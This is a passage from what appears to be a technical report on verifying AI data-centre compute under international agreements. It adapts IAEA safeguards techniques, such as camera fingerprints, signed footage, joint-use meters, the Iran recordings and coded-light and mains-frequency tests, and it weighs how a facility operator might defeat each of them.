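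The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists new capabilities for future cameras, such as non-optical surveillance, among the 17 capabilities for which the agency most needs outside support. The agency also wants to detect breaches of unattended systems faster, particularly breaches that new technology makes possible. In a data centre, heat sensors would be an obvious addition to ordinary cameras, because running servers are warmer than non-working replicas. An operator could heat the replicas, but this would take more effort than fooling an ordinary camera with a printed photograph.

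### Identifying a camera by its noise

The agency can't always sign footage at the sensor, because strong radiation or lack of space may require an analog camera connected by cable to an NGSS module elsewhere. The module signs whatever arrives through the cable, so a false signal would receive a valid signature. *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi, 2014) describes two remedies that the agency was investigating. One was a chip that monitors the wiring for changes in real time. The other was to identify the camera by the sensor pattern noise in its pictures.

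No two pixels in an image sensor respond to light in exactly the same way. A simple model of one pixel is

recorded value = true brightness × (1 + *K*) + random noise

where *K* is a small number that differs from pixel to pixel but stays nearly the same from one picture to the next. The random noise changes each time, so averaging many pictures reduces it and leaves the pattern of *K* values. If the noise in a single picture is ten times as strong as the pattern, averaging 100 pictures makes them equally strong, and averaging 10,000 makes the noise a tenth as strong. An analyst can then test whether the same pattern appears in a disputed picture.

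Simlinger and colleagues ran preliminary tests on pictures from NGSS cameras with commercial forensic software. They called the results promising but said a full assessment would need more tests. The method is attractive for auditing a data centre because it doesn't require the camera to sign anything. An auditor could take reference pictures with the operator's cameras during a visit and later check whether the feed still came from those cameras. This might expose an operator that relayed pictures from another hall.

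The method does not detect replay, because old recordings also contain the pattern, just as they contain the noise that *NoiSense* relies on. It also does not detect a photograph placed in front of the lens, because the real camera adds its pattern to that picture too. The pattern is harder to keep secret than a key, since anyone with enough pictures from a camera can estimate its pattern and add it to false ones. An operator that stores the footage would have enough pictures to do this unless they were encrypted inside the camera.

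Fixed cameras also make the pattern harder to isolate, because the racks are in the same place in every picture and averaging preserves them along with the pattern. The auditor would get a cleaner reference from pictures of a plain, evenly lit surface. Heavy compression and poor light also weaken the pattern. A match is therefore useful supporting evidence about which camera took a picture, but it can't replace a signature.

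### Commercial cameras that sign their pictures

An auditor who cannot obtain a purpose-built safeguards camera could start with a commercial one. ONVIF, an industry standards body for networked security cameras, has a specification for signing video. The camera hashes the frames, signs the hashes in groups and embeds the signatures in the video stream, so copies of the recording keep them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, has a standard designed mainly for published pictures and video. Its "content credentials" are signed records of the device or program that produced a file and of any later edits. ONVIF's approach suits surveillance better, because an auditor wants an unedited stream.

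Both standards depend on how well the camera protects its key. Some cameras keep it in a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that signs data without releasing the key. This makes the key much harder to steal, but the chip signs whatever the camera's processor sends it, so someone who replaces the camera's software may be able to get old pictures signed without stealing the key. The NGSS reduces this risk by enclosing the sensor and the electronics along with the key. The manufacturer often vouches for a commercial camera and may be based in the operator's own country, whereas the nuclear inspectorate certifies its own cameras.

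Nikon's first system for authenticating photographs failed because Nikon protected the signing key poorly, not because the mathematics of the signature failed. In 2011 the Russian software company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the key from a Nikon camera, and published altered photographs that Nikon's verification software accepted as genuine.

In 2025, after Nikon had adopted the C2PA standard, a photographer found that one of its cameras could attach valid credentials to a picture that another camera had taken. Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked the certificates it had issued. The camera's own software had accepted the outside picture, so nobody needed to steal a key. A surveillance camera with the same kind of flaw could sign last month's footage as new.

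Sending the camera's hash chain to the auditor every hour also limits the damage from a stolen key, because nobody can use the key to replace pictures whose hashes the auditor already holds. Everything recorded after the theft is still in doubt. If the auditor can't tell when the theft happened, the safest assumption is that it happened soon after the last inspection that found the camera intact.

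## When the operator owns or holds the recording equipment

A sealed camera protects the record only if the operator lets the auditor install it and take the pictures away, and some operators will refuse. They may prefer to share one set of equipment, to hand over files from their existing security cameras, or to let the auditor install cameras but keep the recordings on site. The table compares these arrangements with the auditor's own sealed camera. The upper rows show who controls each part of the system, and the last four rows show how far the auditor can rely on each claim about the record.

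| | Auditor's sealed camera | Shared device with a separate output for the auditor | Operator's cameras, files handed over | Auditor's cameras, operator keeps the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | Auditor | Auditor, for its own output | Operator or camera maker | Auditor |
| Clock | Auditor | Auditor, for its own output | Operator | Auditor |
| Power | Operator, with a battery in the camera | Operator | Operator | Operator, with a battery in the camera |
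| Lighting | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Placement | Both agree | Mostly the operator | Operator | Both agree |
| Storage | Auditor | Each keeps a copy | Operator | Operator, under the auditor's seal |
| Right device and place | Yes, while the seals hold | Only if seals also protect the sensor and its cable | No | Yes, but only after release and a check of the seals |
| Stated time | Yes | Yes, for the moment the data reach the auditor's output | Only a latest time, if the operator deposited hashes | Yes, but only after release |
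| Unaltered | Yes | Yes, from the auditor's output onwards | Only since the deposit | Yes, but only after release |
| Genuine scene | Not without other evidence | Not without other evidence | No | Not without other evidence |

The operator always controls the lighting and whatever stands in front of the lens, so the auditor needs visits, cameras that watch one another, or a physical challenge to judge whether the scene is genuine. The other three claims depend mainly on who controls the keys and the storage.

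Files from the operator's own cameras are the cheapest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. The operator can make a false file of the same form, so by the simulation argument the file alone proves nothing about the hall. It may still be useful for comparison. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, say that the IAEA may use data from "non-trusted" operator equipment as additional information to check consistency. If security footage shows a busy hall on a day when the grid company's meter recorded almost no load, the operator needs to explain the discrepancy. The auditor learns much less if the footage and meter agree, because an operator that falsifies footage would try to match the meter.

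A shared device gives better evidence if the auditor's copy of the data is made close to the sensor. Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, describe the Enhanced Data Authentication System, which Sandia developed for this purpose. It sits in the signal path of the operator's instrument, makes a byte-for-byte copy of the data, authenticates and encrypts the copy, and sends it to the inspectors without interfering with the plant. Sandia field-tested it at Springfields, a nuclear fuel site in the UK. In a data centre, the obvious use would be on power meters, which the operator needs anyway. If the data is copied at the meter, the operator can falsify it only by interfering with the meter or its wiring, whereas if it is copied at the server that collects the readings, the operator can change every reading first.

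When the auditor owns the cameras but the operator keeps the recordings, the auditor has no footage until the operator releases it. The footage may then be as good a record as any from a sealed camera.

### When the IAEA accepts joint use

Joint use means the operator and the auditor rely on the same monitoring equipment. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement encourages this by requiring the agency to make full use of a state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. Large automated plants also need expensive instruments deep inside the process, where a second set may be impractical. Tolk, who worked at Sandia, and Zendel, who worked at the IAEA, call joint use the only viable way to meet the agency's goals at such plants.

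Sharing can save the agency money on buying, maintaining and operating equipment, and sometimes gives it data it couldn't get with independent instruments. The operator has fewer outside devices to work around. Inspectors and technicians may also receive less radiation, the only one of these benefits that doesn't apply to a data centre. Finch and colleagues add that the number of facilities under safeguards is growing faster than the agency's budget.

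The most obvious danger is that others may doubt the agency's independence if its conclusions rest on somebody else's equipment. The data may also be hard to authenticate, and the extra authentication can cost more than separate equipment. Tolk and Zendel also warn that safeguards become easier to defeat when the operator knows exactly how well the equipment performs and can see its data.

An operator can use even untampered meter readings to cheat if it sees them before declaring its power use. Suppose a hall draws 2,020 kilowatts, of which 20 kilowatts go to two undeclared servers, and the shared meter is accurate to within 1%. If the operator sees that the meter has read 1% low this month, it can declare 2,000 kilowatts and match the reading almost exactly. If it has to declare first, the meter may just as well read 1% high, at about 2,040 kilowatts, and the auditor will ask about the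 difference. Tolk and Zendel therefore say that the agency should not share measurements until the operator has declared. They also advise treating any data that leave a sealed enclosure unencrypted as already shared.

Shared data can reveal when a device has failed, which gives the operator a chance to act while nobody is watching. Similarly, if a motion sensor switches on a camera and the operator can see the trigger signal, the operator can learn how much movement the sensor ignores. Tolk and Zendel therefore want the signal disguised. In a server hall, the camera could send data at a constant rate whether or not anything had triggered it.

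The IAEA accepts joint use only under strict conditions. Its head of safeguards, a deputy director general, must approve each arrangement. According to Finch and colleagues, all parties sharing the equipment must also agree to the arrangement, including the operator, the state regulator and any regional inspectorate. The agency requires a vulnerability analysis of the system as the parties will use it, in addition to the analysis it makes before authorising any instrument. It wants to be involved from the design stage, because adding authentication later has proved expensive and may be impossible. Sensors and data cables must be inside tamper-indicating enclosures. If the equipment does not meet these requirements, the parties must agree on extra measures to compensate.

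The operator gives up a good deal of control over the shared equipment. It can't open the equipment without an inspector present, even after a breakdown. It may have to wait for the data and might never see some of them. The agency must approve and install every upgrade and software patch. These terms would be awkward for cameras that a data centre also uses to catch intruders, since repairs and urgent security patches might have to wait for an inspector. The operator would probably keep its own security cameras as well, which would cancel much of the saving from sharing. Power meters seem better suited to joint use because they need less attention.

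Tolk and Zendel explain the strictness by describing the adversary that the agency designs against. It has the resources of a state and knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. It can probably obtain a copy of the equipment to practise on, may know of unpublished software flaws, and can make exact counterfeits of damaged enclosures. Operators often ask the agency, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust operators want would often let them alter the equipment or the data. They add that without proper protection, the agency would not know whether anyone had ever tampered with its equipment. A private company running a single data centre may have fewer resources than this adversary, but an auditor checking an agreement between states would have to assume that the operator's government might help it.

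Operators can more easily share data they don't mind revealing. Finch and colleagues chose a plant that seals spent nuclear fuel into canisters for burial, where cranes and transport vehicles already record weights and movements. Those records are unlikely to be sensitive, and they would let inspectors follow each canister through the plant. A data centre might share weights from a scale at its loading bay. A full rack of AI servers can weigh more than a tonne, so the scale would register one leaving without revealing anything about the computing it had done. Someone could avoid the scale by carrying single servers out through another door, so the auditor would also need cameras or seals on the other exits.

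### The recordings that stayed in Iran

From 2021 the IAEA had cameras in Iran whose recordings it was not allowed to see. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had accepted more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement required, including cameras in workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped carrying out its commitments from 2019. On 23 February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring, which it regarded as voluntary. Two days earlier, Iran and the IAEA had reached a temporary understanding that the cameras would keep recording and the recordings would stay in Iran under the agency's seal, so that the agency could reconstruct the missing period if Iran returned to the deal.

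Even storing recordings required Iran's continued cooperation, because equipment that doesn't regularly transmit data to IAEA headquarters can't go more than three months without servicing, according to the agency's September 2021 report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. That limit passed around 24 August 2021, while Iran was not answering the agency's requests. On 12 September, the two sides agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and insert new memory cards, while Iran would keep the used cards under seal, according to UN News' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme*. The IAEA's June 2022 report confirms that Iran was allowing the agency to service its equipment every three months.

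Inspectors could keep the equipment running without knowing what the cameras had recorded. The Jerusalem Post reported that the agency told its member states it could not confirm without the recordings whether a new workshop in Esfahan had begun making centrifuge parts, even though the agency had installed the cameras there itself.

Some recordings from the centrifuge workshop near Karaj were lost. Iran removed the agency's four cameras after an incident there on 23 June 2021, which Iran describes as sabotage. When inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, one was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two appeared intact. The inspectors sealed the storage media from three of them without examining the media. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he had "doubts" that the attack explained why they were missing,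 as AFP reported in *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* (2021). The agency did not get replacement cameras into the workshop until December, and it could not rule out that Iran had made parts there in the meantime.

In June 2022, Iran asked the IAEA to remove all the equipment it had installed for the nuclear deal, including 27 cameras. Inspectors stored it at the sites under seal. The agency said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the existing recordings if the cameras were back within three to four weeks. The first cameras were reinstalled at workshops in Esfahan in May 2023, about 11 months later. An Iranian official said Iran would keep the new recordings too until the parties restored the nuclear deal, according to Iran International's *Iran Says 10 IAEA Cameras Reinstalled In Esfahan Nuclear Site*.

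By then the stored recordings covered more than fifteen months, from February 2021 to June 2022, and the IAEA had seen none of them. According to its May 2023 report, the agency would have to compare any recordings it received with Iran's declarations to check whether they were intact, complete and accurate, and it would also need Iran's production records. Even then, it would know too little about the months without cameras, so it concluded that it could not re-establish continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges and would have to start from a new baseline. It could not rule out that Iran had meanwhile made significantly more centrifuges than inspectors had previously seen at the declared sites.

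The IAEA repeated in its September 2025 report that it will not be able to restore this knowledge. In June 2026 the agency could give no information about Iran's current stock of centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) attributes this to the agency's lack of access to the workshops since February 2021. There is no public sign that Iran has released the recordings, and some may no longer exist. In 2022 inspectors left recordings under seal at the Tehran Research Center and at two workshops in Esfahan, and the military attacks of June 2025 hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop in Esfahan.

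An auditor who accepts local storage at a data centre would therefore need a fixed date for each release and an agreed response if the operator misses it. Three months might be a sensible limit between releases, since cameras serviced like the agency's need a visit that often anyway.

An auditor of an AI facility might recover from such a gap more easily. Iran makes its own centrifuges, so no outside supplier can say how many exist, but many AI chips come from a few manufacturers that know how many they have sold. The auditor could recount the servers in the hall and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturers' records. This would not work for chips made in the operator's own country. A recount also would not show what the servers had computed during the gap, or whether they had spent part of it somewhere else.

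### The operator's objections and possible replies

An honest operator also has reasons to object. Pictures of a server hall may reveal its cooling design, network cabling and number of servers, which competitors would like to know. Labels and screens can identify customers or show their data, and the operator may have promised those customers confidentiality. A detailed power log could reveal when a customer runs a large job. Finch and colleagues list proprietary or sensitive data among the drawbacks of shared equipment even at nuclear plants, where outside inspection has been routine for decades.

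The operator may also distrust the auditor's device. A sealed box with a lens, a memory and a network connection could be used to spy, and the operator is not allowed to open it. Even an honest auditor's device might be hacked by somebody else. After the incident at Karaj, Iran refused to let the agency service or replace the cameras there until Iranian authorities had completed security and technical checks, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran allows IAEA to install new cameras at Karaj nuclear site*. The attacks of June 2025 destroyed two buildings at that workshop. A state that expects such attacks has an understandable reason to keep pictures of its workshops in the country, whether or not an attacker could use them.

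One response is to let the operator examine the hardware. Under an agreement described in the IAEA's December 2021 report, the agency would provide a sample camera and technical information for Iranian security and judiciary officials to analyse with inspectors present. According to Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished*, Grossi said that other countries also routinely check new cameras before installation. Such an examination should weaken the agency's security only slightly, because the agency already assumes that an adversary can obtain a copy of its equipment. But finding nothing wrong with a sample doesn't prove that the installed cameras have the same internal components.

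Random selection helps the operator detect cameras that the auditor has altered. For a hall with a dozen cameras, the auditor could bring 24 identical ones. A random draw that neither side can influence picks 12 for the operator to take apart, and the other 12 go on the wall. If the auditor has hidden a transmitter in one camera, the operator has a 50% chance of getting that camera to examine. With two altered cameras, the chance of getting at least one is 76%, and with four it is 95%. One altered camera may be enough for spying, so the operator might want better odds. Bringing 120 cameras and taking 108 apart would raise the chance of finding a single altered one to 90%, at a much higher price. A cheaper option is to replace a randomly chosen installed camera every few months. The operator can take the old one apart once the auditor has removed its keys and recordings.

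The same draw can protect the auditor if the operator supplies the cameras and the auditor takes half of them to its own laboratory. In both cases, neither side should install a camera that the other has handled alone, because the other side could have altered it during the examination. Taking a camera apart may also miss a small change inside a chip, like those *SenTrojan* describes.

Information could leave the hall in the camera's ordinary output as well as through a hidden transmitter. If the camera encrypts everything it sends, the operator can't check that the data contain only pictures. If the camera instead signed its pictures without encrypting them, the operator could inspect each one before passing it on. Tolk and Zendel would count those pictures as shared, and the operator would learn about blind spots and failures from them. This may be acceptable in a server hall, since the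 operator can already see the cameras and knows what is in front of them. The auditor would have to limit the time for inspection, or the operator could use inspection to delay pictures it didn't want the auditor to see.

The camera could protect some secrets by blacking out an agreed area, such as a control desk, before signing the picture. The auditor could then verify the rest without receiving that part. The blacked-out area should not include a route along which someone could carry a server, because the auditor wouldn't see it happen. A low-resolution picture may work better. At one pixel per centimetre, a server 45 centimetres wide spans 45 pixels and a sheet of paper in front of another camera measures about 21 by 30 pixels, while letters three millimetres high are smaller than a pixel. The auditor could see someone remove a server but couldn't read its label. Replicas would also be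 harder to recognise, so the auditor would still need to inspect equipment closely during visits.

The power log can also be made coarser, but brief changes then become harder to detect. If a server drawing 10 kilowatts is unplugged for five minutes, the hall's load falls by 10 kilowatts in a minute-by-minute log but by only 0.8 kilowatts in an hourly average. In a hall that draws two megawatts, nobody would notice the smaller change. Hourly averages would still show that a large part of the hall had shut down for a day.

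On-site review would let the operator keep all the footage inside the building. The auditor's staff would watch it there, on a sealed computer that never leaves, and take away only their conclusions. If the cameras send the auditor a hash of the footage every hour, which reveals nothing about the images, the reviewers can check that nobody has changed the footage since its hash was sent. The operator could still destroy the footage or refuse to let the reviewers in. An encrypted copy in a third country would protect against destruction, but an operator that held part of the key could still prevent anyone from opening the copy.

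There seems to be no public record of an AI data centre trying random selection, masked views or on-site review for an outside auditor. An agreement to allow on-site review would have to specify what happens when the reviewers find something suspicious. If they can't take the relevant pictures with them, the operator can deny the finding and nobody outside the building can check who is right.

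## Experiments with light as a challenge to the camera

A sealed camera signs whatever reaches its lens, so the auditor needs some other way to test the scene. One approach is to change the light in the hall at moments the operator can't predict, then look for the change in the footage. Old footage inserted into the feed would not show the change. A photograph placed in front of the lens might reflect some of the light, but the shadows printed on it would not move when a different lamp came on.

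### Spots of light on a toolbox

Baldwin and colleagues tried this in 2014 with a camera arrangement meant for places too radioactive for electronics. They replaced the lens of a nuclear safeguards camera and set the camera about two metres behind mirrors that collected the picture, which a relay lens focused onto the sensor. The long optical path gave an intruder more room to insert a false picture before the camera signed it, so they also sent light in the opposite direction. LEDs near the camera shone down a parallel tube, and a mirror at the far end cast a spot onto the scene, a toolbox.

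The four LEDs had wavelengths of 455, 625, 735 and 850 nanometres, from blue to infrared. Lasers would have been brighter, but they can injure eyes and an operator might refuse them. If each LED is either on or off, there are 16 combinations, so a guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The chance of guessing correctly for ten pictures in a row is about one in a trillion.

The blue spot was clearly visible to the naked eye in a brightly lit room. In slides for a talk that October, Baldwin and colleagues showed the scene with and without a spot, next to an image computed from the difference between the two. If a pixel has a brightness of 90 without the LED and 94 with it, the difference is 4, while an unchanged pixel gives 0. Software could therefore find spots too faint for a person to notice.

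Much of the system did not exist yet. Baldwin and colleagues still had to automate the extraction of the spots and synchronize the LEDs with the camera, and they were still working on ways to change the number, size and position of the spots. The experiment showed that the light appears in the picture. It did not show how often the check would catch a fake, because they reported no attempt to deceive the system. The required LED brightness is also unclear, because the paper lists powers of up to one watt and the slides list about one milliwatt.

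In this design, the light source can share a housing with the camera, so the auditor needn't install anything else in the server hall. Baldwin and colleagues expected it to work with ordinary surveillance cameras as well.

A single lamp that switches on and off would be too simple a challenge, because an attacker can save one picture of each state and replay whichever is needed, as Valente and Cárdenas (2015) point out in *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras*. They instead put a display in view of a commercial security camera and showed random strings on it, as plain text or QR codes, replacing each string within seconds. Software read the string from the footage and compared it with the one sent.

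Reading errors are inevitable, so for plain text they propose adding up the mismatches over time:

*S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k* − 1) + *e*(*k*) − *d*)

Here *e*(*k*) is the share of wrong characters in the *k*th string, and *d* is slightly more than the usual share. Suppose honest footage has 5% wrong characters on average and *d* is 6%. The total then stays near zero for honest footage, but if 90% of the characters in replayed footage are wrong, it rises by 0.84 with each string and passes an alarm level of 3 at the fourth.

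Valente and Cárdenas were mainly concerned with attackers who had hacked the camera. A facility operator, however, can read the display in its own hall and paste the displayed string into old footage. Light that falls on the whole scene is harder to add to old footage because it changes each surface by a different amount.

### A code hidden in a lamp's flicker

In *Noise-Coded Illumination* (2025), Michael, Hao and colleagues, mostly at Cornell University, made lamps flicker slightly in a random pattern that resembles ordinary video noise. Someone who knows the pattern, which serves as a secret code, can find it in the footage.

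For one point in a still scene, the brightness that the camera records at time *t* is

*y*(*t*) = (*l* + *c*(*t*)) × *r* + *n*(*t*)

where *l* is the lamp's normal brightness, *c*(*t*) is the code, *r* is the share of the lamp's light that reaches the camera from that point, and *n*(*t*) is noise. To estimate *r*, the analyst multiplies the brightness of each frame by the code, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the squared code values:

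*r* ≈ Σ *c*(*t*) *y*(*t*) / Σ *c*(*t*)²

The table shows an invented example with eight frames and no noise. The code is +1 when the lamp is slightly brighter than normal and −1 when it is slightly dimmer.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Server in the hall now | 102 | 98 | 98 | 102 | 102 | 98 | 102 | 98 | 2 |
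| Server pasted in later | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Footage made under an older code | 102 | 102 | 98 | 98 | 102 | 102 | 98 | 98 | 0 |

For the real server, the four bright frames add to 408 and the four dim ones to 392. The difference is 16, and dividing by 8 gives 2. The other two rows cancel out.

Repeating the calculation for every pixel produces what Michael and colleagues call a code image, which shows the scene as if the coded lamp were the only light. Light from other lamps cancels out because it doesn't follow the code. Objects pasted into the video usually appear black.

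Real footage is noisy, so eight frames are not enough. If the noise is typically 3 brightness levels per frame, the error in the estimate is about 3/√8, or 1.1, which makes a result of 2 unconvincing. Michael and colleagues used 450 frames (15 seconds at 30 frames per second) in most experiments, which would reduce the error to 0.14. Averaging each block of four pixels would halve the error but make the image coarser.

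The code also dates the footage. Software compares each stretch of video with the whole code and finds the time at which the two match best. In untouched footage, the matching times advance steadily. A cut produces a jump, and the size of the jump shows how much time is missing. If an operator replayed June's coded footage in October, it would match the June part of the code.

Michael and colleagues kept the flicker between 2 and 9 hertz. Cameras running at 24 frames per second can't reliably capture flicker above 12 hertz, and slower changes might trigger the camera's automatic exposure. Several lamps can share this range if each has its own frequencies, and each yields a separate code image. One lamp cost less than $50, although its dimming circuit needed a modification, and ordinary computer screens worked without hardware changes.

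### The forger's second problem

To add a server to ordinary footage, a forger has to make it look right under all the lights in the room. Coded light adds a second, harder task, because the server must also look right under each coded lamp alone. It must cast a shadow on its neighbours in the code image, even where the ceiling lights make that shadow almost invisible in the normal picture. A forger without the code can't check the result. Michael and colleagues argue that even a forger who has the code must fake two consistent pictures instead of one.

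Michael and colleagues tested the method against forgers who knew about it and tried to estimate the code from the video. Small errors in the estimate tended to leave traces of the original footage or make the added object inconsistent with its surroundings. The researchers caution that new attacks may do better.

The method worked in nine real scenes, including a lecture hall, a television-style interview and a public event where an audience of over 100 people did not notice the flicker. The forgeries included altered presentation slides, added objects, a deepfake, hidden cuts and changes of speed. In the interview, the forger replaced an answer with words from an earlier sound check, and the code showed that the speaker had said them before the question. In another test, the software detected that a video had been slowed to 0.6 times its original speed, even after video-hosting sites compressed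 it. The software could often recover the timing even when the code changed pixels by less than one brightness level on average. Most of these results are individual demonstrations, so they don't establish how many forgeries the method would miss in regular use.

Constant movement blurs the code images. Dark, shadowed or overexposed areas contain little of the code, and strong uncoded light adds noise that obscures it. Outdoors, the software could not match the video to the code in sunlight until it gave more weight to shaded areas. Very heavy compression damages the code images sooner than the timing.

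A forgery that multiplies a pixel's brightness by the same factor in every frame is especially hard to detect, because the coded and uncoded light change together, as they would if the surface were a different colour. An operator might use this to alter the serial number on a flat label, but not to add a server, which would need new shapes and shadows.

### Dating footage by the mains

Ordinary lamps may already provide a time marker. A power grid's frequency is nominally 50 or 60 hertz but drifts slightly as supply and demand change. As *"Seeing" Electric Network Frequency from Events* (2023) explains, lamps connected to the grid flicker at twice the grid's frequency, which people can't see but cameras can record. The drift is almost identical across an interconnected grid, according to *Detecting the Presence of ENF Signal in Digital Videos* (2019), so a reference can be recorded at any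 socket on that grid. An analyst extracts the drift from the footage and looks for the same pattern in the reference.

The flicker is faster than a normal camera's frame rate, so it appears in the footage at a lower frequency. At 30 frames per second, a flicker of 100 hertz looks like one of 10 hertz, because 100 − 3 × 30 = 10. If the grid rises from 50 to 50.02 hertz, the apparent flicker rises to 10.04 hertz. A simple frequency analysis needs about 25 seconds of video to distinguish these two apparent frequencies, and dating the video takes a series of such measurements. On a 60-hertz grid, the flicker is almost exactly four times the frame rate, so it nearly disappears from the footage. Analysts can avoid this problem with cameras that expose the rows of each frame one after another and so sample the light many times per frame. *Analysis of Rolling Shutter Effect on ENF based Video Forensics*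 (2019) covers this approach.

With one reference reading per second, a correct match could date a video to within about a second, but a false match could be wrong by months. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, found that noise determines whether dating is possible at all. After noise, the length of the recording matters most, followed by the length of the reference. A one-day reference has 86,400 possible starting points and a one-year reference has about 31.5 million, so the longer reference allows many more accidental matches. An auditor who only wants to confirm a stated time can search a few minutes on either side of it.

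However, an operator can also record the grid's frequency. *Electric Network Frequency Optical Sensing Devices* (2023) describes a simple light sensor that does this from a room's lamps. The operator can then add today's flicker to last month's footage, so by the simulation argument a match is no evidence that the footage is current if the operator expects the check. Researchers have published work on defeating mains-frequency analysis and on countering such attacks. The method also can't detect footage relayed from another hall on the same grid, because both halls have the same flicker.

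A missing signal is also weak evidence, because some LED lamps hardly flicker and a hall may run on backup power. Mains flicker is probably most useful for old recordings whose owner never expected anyone to check the flicker.

### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

Several groups have tried other ways of linking a video to the place where it was filmed. *Active Light Modulation to Counter Manipulation of Speech Visual Content* (Schwartz, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes Spotlight, a device built to protect public speeches. Spotlight films the speaker, reduces the face and lip movements to a 150-bit summary, and protects the summary with a secret key. It then projects the result onto a nearby surface as flicker that people can't see, so that everyone filming the speech records it too.

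Schwartz and colleagues tested Spotlight on 257 minutes of live speeches and more than 1,300 pairs of real and fake videos. They report that it detected all the falsified videos overall, though detection was less reliable when a forger had changed as little as 1.35 seconds. It worked at up to three metres and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The researchers assumed that nobody would shine interfering light at the site or tamper with the device, but a data centre operator could do both. The summary would also have to describe servers instead of faces.

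*Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (Kawachi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) describes a lamp that varies the colour of its light instead of its brightness, switching between two mixtures of LEDs that look equally white to people but slightly different to a camera. The lamp can transmit 15 bits per second to cameras running at 30 to 60 frames per second, enough for 128 bits in a ten-second clip. At that rate, one of the NIST beacon's 512-bit values would take 34 seconds to transmit, so a lamp in a server hall could put each minute's value into the scene as well as the signature.

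*NOWA* (2025) puts the watermark in the camera's optics. A specially shaped transparent mask in front of the sensor leaves a hidden pattern in every picture, and later editing disturbs it. The tests against attacks were simulations, although a physical version of the mask produced good pictures. Like sensor pattern noise, the mask's pattern can help identify the camera but can't show that the scene is genuine.

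*Moiré Video Authentication* (Qing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs no lamp, only a small patch with two layers of fine lines placed in the scene. The overlapping lines form broad bands. When the camera or the patch moves sideways, the bands move about 42 times as far as one layer appears to move against the other. In a real video, after correction for any turning of the camera, the bands move in proportion to the patch's movement across the picture. Qing and colleagues recorded 87 real videos and found that AI-generated videos failed to reproduce this relationship.

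A fixed camera facing a motionless rack would record no such movement. The patches might suit a video walkthrough, in which a technician carries the camera past them, but an old recording of a walkthrough would still pass the test. Footage rendered by software that simulates the path of light could also pass, since Qing and colleagues used such software to produce accurate test videos.

### Coded light in a server hall

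There seems to be no published test of coded light in a working data centre. The experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Schwartz and colleagues mainly concern forgers who alter a video after the event. The operator of a server hall is present while the lamp flickers, and could place a light sensor beside it to read the code immediately, however well the code is hidden in the video.

A still hall also makes the second problem much easier. Light from different lamps adds up, so an operator that has measured how the full hall looks under each of 20 coded lamps can calculate how it would look under any combination of them. Projected spots have the same weakness, since 400 measurements would cover every possible pattern of 100 positions and four colours. The operator could then remove the servers and keep producing pictures with the right flicker and shadows. People walking through the hall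 would complicate the calculation, but a server hall may be empty for hours.

Coded light is therefore much more useful with a sealed camera. The operator can't get the camera to sign a calculated picture directly, so it has to show the picture on a screen in front of the lens. The screen must respond to the lamp almost instantly. A 50-millisecond delay would shift a 9-hertz flicker by nearly half a cycle, which the auditor could detect if the camera and lamp shared an accurate clock. Dummy servers would still pass, because they reflect light much as real ones do.

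The auditor also has to control the lamp. If the operator runs the lighting system that produces the code, it knows the code in advance and can prepare false footage to match. A separate lamp with its own battery and tamper-indicating enclosure would avoid this. Putting it in the camera's housing would avoid a separate installation, but a lamp beside the lens casts most of its shadows out of the camera's view. A second sealed lamp at the other end of the aisle would make the shadows visible and harder to fake.

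The auditor should keep the code secret at least until the camera has sent the hash of the footage. Otherwise, somebody could edit the footage to match the code before the hash is sent. Secrecy protects well against a hacker or a storage company that has only the video. It protects less well against the operator, which can measure the light in the hall, but it still forces the operator to produce the fake before the hash is due.

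A coded lamp works best without competing light, so dark halls help, but black racks reflect little of the lamp's light. Kawachi and colleagues ignore any pixel that never reaches half of full brightness, which could exclude most of the picture in a dim hall. White panels on the racks would reflect more light. Indicator lights on the servers produce their own light, so they may look dark in a code image even when the footage is genuine. The auditor could leave out these small areas, since the lights don't move.

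Surveillance recorders often save space by storing only the parts of a picture that change noticeably, which might remove a flicker of less than one brightness level. The results from video-hosting sites are encouraging but don't show whether the flicker would survive this kind of recording, so the auditor would have to test the code with the actual recorder and settings.

Frame rate may be the biggest obstacle to using existing safeguards cameras. The NGSS takes at most one picture per second, too few to follow a flicker of 2 to 9 hertz as Michael and colleagues did. Projected spots would suit it better, because the lamp could show a new pattern for each picture. A slower code could also work, but collecting 450 pictures at one every 30 seconds would take 3 hours and 45 minutes.

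Continuous video would avoid the wait, but a dozen cameras running at 30 frames per second would record about 933 million frames in 30 days, compared with about a million still pictures. The auditor could instead take stills throughout the month and add 15-second bursts of video at random times, each long enough for one code image.

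## Experiments with radio waves and sensor signals

Coded light helps an auditor most when the camera is sealed and trusted. The radio check by Tobisch and colleagues doesn't require a trusted sensor on site or a secure connection to it.

### A radio fingerprint of a sealed room

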